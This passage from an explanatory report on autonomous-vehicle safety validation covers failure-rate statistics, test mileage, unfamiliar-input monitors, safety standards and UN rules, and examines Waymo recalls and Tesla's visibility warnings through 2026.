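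The shares have to describe the planned service, because the test fleet may seek out difficult roads. The company can use trial drives, weather records and roadworks permits to help estimate them. Each kilometre can belong to only one row, so wet work zones may need a row of their own. Collisions and needless stops need separate sums, or a drop in needless stops could hide a rise in collisions. The rates must also be right in absolute terms, since a simulator that understated them tenfold would put district B at about 0.37, well within the limit.

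The formula leaves out any condition that nobody listed. The shares add up to 100% only because the company assigned every kilometre to some row, and it may have counted a flooded underpass as "rain". If unlisted conditions made up 0.1% of the driving in district A and the planner failed in them once every 1,000 kilometres, the total would rise from 1.67 to about 2.67 failures per million kilometres.

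The company can estimate how often its cars will encounter kinds of situations that never appeared in trial drives, using a method developed by I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose reviewers label the most unusual situation in each of 10,000 trial drives, and 12 kinds of situations appear exactly once. The chance that the next drive brings a new kind is then about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. The method doesn't estimate how well the planner would handle these new situations.

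### How many miles are enough

If a planner fails with probability p in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n miles with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

Even a long test can leave a loose upper bound on the failure rate in a rare condition. In a million kilometres of ordinary driving in district A, the car would cover only 10,000 kilometres of work zones. If it failed there at a rate of 50 per million kilometres, it would still have a 61% chance of finishing the test without a work-zone failure. With no failures, the upper bound for work zones would be 300 per million kilometres, which could add 3 per million to the overall rate in A and 15 in B.

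The company should therefore give work zones a larger share of the test distance than their share of the driving. If dᵢ is the test distance in condition i, the variance of the overall estimate is Σ wᵢ²λᵢ/dᵢ. For a fixed total distance, the variance is smallest when each dᵢ is proportional to wᵢ√λᵢ. Work zones would then get about 6% of the test distance for district A and 26% for district B. The company has to start with a guess at the rates λᵢ, perhaps from simulation, and revise it as results come in.

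Deaths are so rare that a fleet must drive a very long distance to measure its death rate. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. The US rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

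A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by covering 275 million miles without a death. After one death, it would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same conclusion. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. The paper objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. Even with an exact Poisson calculation, a fleet with ten deaths would need about 1.6 billion miles to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

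#### Why a software change weakens the count

All these calculations assume that the planner stays the same. If a fleet has driven 200 million miles without a death, split evenly across ten software versions, the current version's 20 million miles give an upper bound no lower than 15 deaths per 100 million miles.

It is hard to show that miles driven before a change to a learned planner still count, even if the company considers the change small, since even a different random seed changed how the networks of Codevilla and colleagues failed. A UN paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, treats a retrained model as a new system version that needs to be validated and assessed again. A sensible minimum is to run the old and new versions on the same scenarios and examine every one that the old version passed and the new one failed. Comparing only the total number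 of failures could miss new ones if the new version also fixed as many old ones.

#### Using events that happen more often

If a warning sign occurs 1,000 times as often as a death, a fleet can estimate how often the sign occurs with about a thousandth of the driving needed to estimate the death rate. The European Commission tested two possible warning signs on recordings of human drivers, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and the time to a possible collision did so with an AUC of 0.832.

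A learned planner may crash without earlier warning signs such as short following distances. In simulation, Alpamayo 1.5 often failed to brake for stationary obstacles. A planner with that fault could still keep a generous gap in moving traffic, so its following distances would not reveal the risk. Pairing real drives with simulations, as in Sim2Val, can reduce the number of real drives needed for an equally precise estimate, though it works poorly for rare crashes.

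### Narrowing the operating domain

If the company keeps its cars out of work zones, the estimated failure rate falls to 1.18 per million kilometres in district A and 1.21 in district B. Both districts then meet the limit without any change to the model.

Some work zones will appear overnight or be missing from the city's records. If the cars avoid only 90% of work zones, the rate in district B is about 1.47. The car also needs a safe response when it meets one. The term for the result in the UN rules is a mitigated risk condition, and the examples in a Canadian proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs are stopping in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space. Stopping in a live lane may itself cause a crash, so the estimate should include failures while the car is leaving its operating domain.

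#### Expanding in stages

After n kilometres without a failure, the company can expect at most about 3m/n failures in the next m kilometres, at 95% confidence. If it has driven 1 million kilometres and plans another million, that limit is about 3 failures. If it instead expands at once to 20 million, it could have up to about 60 before it has time to learn from the first few.

This bound holds only while the software and the mix of conditions stay the same. Changing one thing at a time is therefore better, for instance extending the service to night hours before adding new streets. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) mentions new behaviours, traffic density and types of moving object, which are useful to compare before entering another district.

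The company should also decide before launch which results would halt the expansion. If the estimate of 1.67 failures per million kilometres for district A is right, five or more failures in the first million kilometres would happen only about 3% of the time. Five would therefore be a good reason to stop and find out which share or rate was wrong. The company might set the threshold for serious injuries at one.

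### Monitors for unfamiliar input

A monitor is a program that runs beside the planner and scores how unusual the input looks at each moment. It might use the error in predicting the next frame, like Jaiswal's surprise score, or the detector's uncertainty about the objects in view. When the score passes a threshold, the car slows down, stops or asks a remote operator for help. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms.

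False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a monitor seems accurate. In a related example, Cercola and colleagues built a hazard detector from Alpamayo 1.5 that looked for obstacles rather than unfamiliarity. With the model's written reasoning as an extra trigger, it caught 87% of hazards and raised false alarms in 18% of safe scenes. If one scene in 100 contained a hazard, 10,000 scenes would produce 87 correct alarms and 1,782 false ones, so only about one alarm in 21 would be real. A car could perhaps slow slightly at each alarm, but it couldn't stop every time.

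Distribution shift can also affect a monitor, as it did Cercola and colleagues' automatic readout in AlpaSim. A company should therefore test its monitor on kinds of change it didn't use to set the threshold, and report misses for each kind. A monitor with an overall detection rate of 95% could still miss every case of a completely blocked road.

The benefit also depends on whether the monitor and the planner fail in the same places. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of the work zones in district B and the car always stops safely when it does. If the planner is as likely to fail in the zones the monitor misses as in those it detects, work zones add 0.5 to the failure rate instead of 2.5, and the total is 1.65. But suppose both programs recognise work zones by their cones, and all the planner's work-zone failures happen where there are no cones. The monitor misses those zones too, so the total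 stays at 3.65.

Some dangerous situations don't look unusual, such as a junction with a new traffic rule or a light turning green in front of a car that has learned to stay stopped. Harmless changes, such as a new camera, can also set off constant alarms. The next section covers Tesla's visibility monitor and Waymo's service restrictions, which show how such controls have worked on public roads.

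### What a safety case has to argue

UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. For the planner above, the main claim might be that it will fail fewer than twice per million kilometres in district A. That claim depends on other claims about the shares, the rates, the simulator and the car's response to unlisted conditions. Listing these separately lets a reviewer object to a specific one, for example because the company counted work zones only in winter.

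#### The industry standards

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any faulty part. It distinguishes inadequate specification, such as never deciding what the car should do at a blocked road, from inadequate performance, such as a planner that drives on when the specification requires a stop. A learned shortcut usually counts as inadequate performance, because the network is working exactly as trained. The standard also covers activities after release, so a safety case has to explain how the company will keep looking for such weaknesses. The 2022 edition is current, and ISO's French page, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, lists the second edition as a newly registered project.

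ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, applies more specifically to AI in production vehicles. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by errors or inadequate output from AI elements, and has a separate clause on data, including whether the data is complete. For this planner, a convincing argument would include the number of work-zone scenes by day and by night, and the number in which each suspect cue appeared without its usual cause. A total of 100,000 recorded hours would not provide either count. ISO published the document in December 2024 and now lists it for revision. In 2026 it also registered projects for ISO 8800-1, on vocabulary, and ISO 8800-2, on general requirements.

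UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, is the most explicit about these problems. Its scope includes the effects of incomplete or biased training, test and field data, and of inaccurate simulation models (UL, 2023). It requires a safety case, which is an argument that analysis, simulation, closed-course testing and road testing together show adequate safety, for the first vehicle and for each software update. It sets no minimum test mileage (UL, 2023). The third edition, from March 2023, was still the latest in June 2026.

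When UL introduced the standard in 2020, it said the standard set no pass or fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. A company could therefore write a thorough safety case for a risk limit that is far too lenient, so someone else has to judge the limit.

#### The UN rules

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules on automated driving in June 2026. Both require a safety case, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists an audited safety management system, credible test tools and monitoring after release among the other requirements. Automated vehicles must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. A fair comparison would weight human failure rates by the shares of clear roads, rain and work zones that the service will encounter, since a national average includes many roads it will never use.

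The two sets differ in legal status. The parties established Global Technical Regulation No. 26 by consensus on 24 June 2026, with three abstentions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It doesn't automatically apply to companies. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to begin adding all or part of it to national law, or to give notice if it can't.

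UN Regulation No. 185, which provides for the approval of vehicles, was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026) on 30 July gave countries six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before late January 2027, and it fails if more than a fifth of them object. UN News had reported that the rules would take effect sooner, in about a month.

Several provisions are directly relevant to distribution shift and misleading tests. June amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors run their own tests inside, at the edge of or outside the operating domain. A test at the edge could show whether a car that isn't approved for work zones detects that it has entered one.

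The rules don't yet settle how to treat a single network that handles the whole driving task. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN working group identify the problems such systems raise, including the difficulty of tracing the cause of an accident, before considering amendments. The Netherlands proposed regulating AI through a company's procedures for data, validation and changes, partly to avoid reapproving every model update. That would make updates quicker, but regulators would rely more on the company's own comparison of the old and new versions. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

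### Questions for an outside reviewer

1. Who measured the share of each condition, on which routes and in which season? Ask for the overall rate again with the share of each rare condition multiplied by five.

2. How many kilometres and failures lie behind each rate, and which software version drove them? Where there were no failures, the estimate should use the upper bound and not zero.

3. How would a model without cameras, or a car at constant speed, have scored on the same tests? A result close to the planner's means that the test supports very little.

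4. Which shortcuts did the team look for, and what did it change in the scene or the input to find them? The answer should name a test that the planner would have failed if the shortcut were still there.

5. How many training scenes separate each suspect cue from its cause? If the answer is none, a better training objective isn't a sufficient reply.

6. Which tests did the team keep unseen until it had finished tuning? The reviewer should add some new ones, including a few just outside the operating domain.

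7. How many failures on real roads did the simulator miss when the team ran matching tests? Agreement between the two overall failure rates is not enough.

8. What does the car do when a road closes while it is already on it? Ask to see this on a road where the map shows nothing unusual.

9. How often does the monitor miss the situations in which the planner fails, and how many false alarms does it raise per hour of driving?

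10. Which results would make the company shrink or stop the service, and who has the authority to do it that day?

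## What fleets met on the road after release

When a manufacturer in the United States decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it files a recall report with NHTSA. Waymo owns all of its cars, so a Waymo recall usually means a software update or a new limit on where the cars may drive. A recall includes every vehicle with the fault, whether or not the fault has caused an incident in that vehicle. One recall in 2026 covered 3,791 cars after a single car failed to stop for a flooded road.

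### School buses

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for one, then drove on before the arm had folded back. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to the interaction of a software release dated 20 August with an existing feature that kept cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off.

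The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release. Running the old and new versions on the same school-bus scenes might have exposed the difference, but only if the scenes were long enough. Many of these cars stopped correctly but set off again too early, so a test that ended a few seconds after the car stopped would have recorded a pass.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. The failure may have been rare per encounter. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If that meant 2,000 a week, there was about one citation per 1,200 encounters, and a test with 1,000 encounters would have had a 43% chance of showing no failure. The true failure rate was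 probably higher, because the Austin citations relied on cameras mounted on the buses.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 1 December, a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute while loading students, according to the school district's police chief in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* (2025). Austin had documented 23 violations and Atlanta nine by late January, Blad reports.

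The update may have repaired the fault that Waymo found and left another in place. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), Austin and Atlanta schools had counted 26 passes between them by early December. That is more than twice the 12 that Waymo linked to the fault. Atlanta's count also starts in May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blames.

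In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 cars. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after the date Waymo gave for finishing the update. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

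### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo describes this defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), saying that its cars might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

In simulation, Alpamayo 1.5 also slowed for some obstacles before hitting them, but the resemblance doesn't show that the two systems share a fault. Waymo left the space for the cause blank on this recall form, as it did for the school buses (where it explained the fault elsewhere on the form) and for the construction zones below. An outsider can't tell whether the behaviour came from too few recordings of floods, a learned shortcut, a sensor that can't measure depth, or a deliberate choice to slow rather than stop for standing water because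 most of it is harmless.

Waymo's first remedy was to narrow the operating domain. On the day of the incident, it changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report on 6 May, and NHTSA (2026) told the company to amend the report to describe one.

Later that month, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April limits applied to faster roads, so they may have worked as intended without covering slower streets. A restriction like this also depends on predicting where water will collect.

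### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. Its cars entered freeway construction zones in spring 2026 and, after a software update, again in the autumn. The spring incidents in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars. The autumn incidents led to recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 cars. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes the second recall.

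| Dates in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Limited freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Limited freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 June and resumed freeway trips from 25 June |
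| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes | Stopped all freeway trips, with a software remedy still in development |

Waymo attributed the May incidents to its cars wrongly prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". These faults need different repairs. The June update addressed both and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Because Waymo made these changes at once, it is unclear from the autumn incidents which part of the repair fell short.

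Twelve of the 13 spring incidents happened on two days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones, so these incidents are closer to a few failures at a few sites than to 13 independent ones. Successes are linked in the same way, so a hundred safe trips past one work zone are weak evidence about the next. A developer calculating an upper bound on the failure rate should therefore count separate work zones as well as miles.

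The spring incidents occurred within 38 days and the autumn ones within 40, so the counts show no obvious improvement. But Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and expanded its service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The cars may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn, in which case the rate per mile could have fallen. Judging the update would require knowing how many closures the cars encountered before and after it.

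On 11 November, without waiting for such a comparison, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from driving or testing its driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and a car that tried to pass police during a traffic break the next day. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, patrol cars weave across all the lanes to hold traffic back.

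The June update had improved how the car responded to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen anywhere on a freeway, so a test limited to police cars beside cones would not have covered it.

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The DMV said they had recurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures. Eleven incidents in 40 days, after a recall for nearly the same problem, support the DMV's description. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them. It also stopped freeway trips in its other markets. The California ban will last until the company shows the DMV that its corrections work.

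### A police officer hidden from view

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped for an officer directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, crossing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo sent out a software update between mid-September and 6 November. It filed recall 26E087 on 19 November, the same day as the recall for closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the total for both recalls at 4,488 cars, Waymo's entire driverless fleet.

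Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's report on what is probably the same crash, although the published copy hides the exact day. The car was travelling at 8 mph at a junction in Austin where police were directing traffic. Tow trucks removed both vehicles, and nobody reported an injury. Waymo wrote that its car had stopped and then moved into the junction "after cross traffic cleared", but mentioned neither an order to stop nor a blocked view. A researcher who relied on the crash report would probably miss the condition that later led to a recall.

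Waymo also marked the crash as within the car's operating domain. Hand-directed traffic is hard to exclude from a city service, because police may take over any junction after a crash or a power cut.

A developer could test for this failure with two simulated scenes in which a lorry hides the officer. The scenes differ only in the officer's last signal before that, which is stop in one and go in the other. Once the officer is hidden, the camera images are identical, so a planner that receives only the current frame can't respond correctly in both scenes. This is another drawback of removing history to prevent copying. AutoSpies concludes that the Waymo car apparently forgot the order, but the car could also have retained the order and treated a clear junction as permission to go.

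### Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must be ready to take over. It relies on cameras, and Tesla added a monitor that should detect when something impairs them and alert the driver. NHTSA began investigating the monitor in 2024, after a Tesla using the system struck and killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, including the fatal one.

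NHTSA found that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. At 100 km/h, a warning one second before impact leaves the driver 28 metres to react. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes with missing or late warnings. In each of these, NHTSA said, the system had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

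The monitor therefore missed some of the situations in which the driving system failed. Because a person has to take over, developers also need to measure how many seconds of warning the monitor gives.

Tesla updated the monitor after the pedestrian's death, but a later analysis found that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. Jalopnik blames the lack of radar, which glare and fog affect much less than cameras. Radar might well have helped the cars track traffic ahead, but its absence doesn't fully explain the missing warnings, since software can often detect that an image is washed out even when it can't identify the objects in it. NHTSA's findings don't settle how much of the problem comes from the cameras, the training data or the design of the monitor.

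Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles would require knowing how far those vehicles drove with the system on and how much of that driving was in poor visibility. NHTSA also believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

### Waymo's crash rate against human drivers

Waymo reported no collisions in the autumn freeway incidents or in the school-bus incidents covered by its recall, so none of them would raise its crash rate. The most detailed independent comparison of that rate with human drivers' comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people report to police. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

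It is hard to decide what counts as a crash in such a comparison. During most of the study period, companies had to report any physical contact involving a driverless car, while human drivers report fewer than half of their crashes to police. Teoh and colleagues started with 977 incidents involving several companies' automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed those that happened off public roads, happened under manual control or involved no real crash. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of them.

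The three researchers then calculated Waymo's driverless crash rate per mile and compared it with the rate of police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways. Their judgements are subjective, though at least two of the three had to agree on each one. Waymo supplied the mileage, and the figures for human drivers cover all times of day, which may not match when Waymo's cars were busiest.

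A larger limitation is that the study's data end before Waymo's driverless cars used freeways and before every recall described here. In 2024, the cars drove about 39 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The company's total had reached 271.3 million by November 2026, according to TechRadar's *Waymo pulls driverless taxis from all US highways*, so most of that driving happened after the study period.

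According to Waymo's own more recent figures, which Potter reports, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. These figures cover more severe outcomes than the institute's 68%, so the difference doesn't show that the cars have improved. A separate analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road.

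Comparisons with human drivers also depend on where they begin. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that the company's model predicted an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison puts the human in the same situation as the car, but NHTSA is also examining how the car should behave near a school at drop-off time, including its speed before the child appeared.

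A low average can coexist with repeated failure in one condition. Suppose that human drivers crash equally often everywhere. A fleet crashes 70% less often than they do on 99.5% of its miles, but five times as often in work zones, which make up the other 0.5%. Its overall crash rate, as a share of the human one, is

0.995 × 0.3 + 0.005 × 5 = 0.32,

or 68% lower. If the company then fixed the work-zone problem completely, so that the fleet was 70% better there too, the overall figure would improve by only two percentage points. Few people would notice that change in an annual safety report, but it would matter a great deal to a road crew. California's order treated the two kinds of driving separately: it took Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways and let them continue on surface streets.
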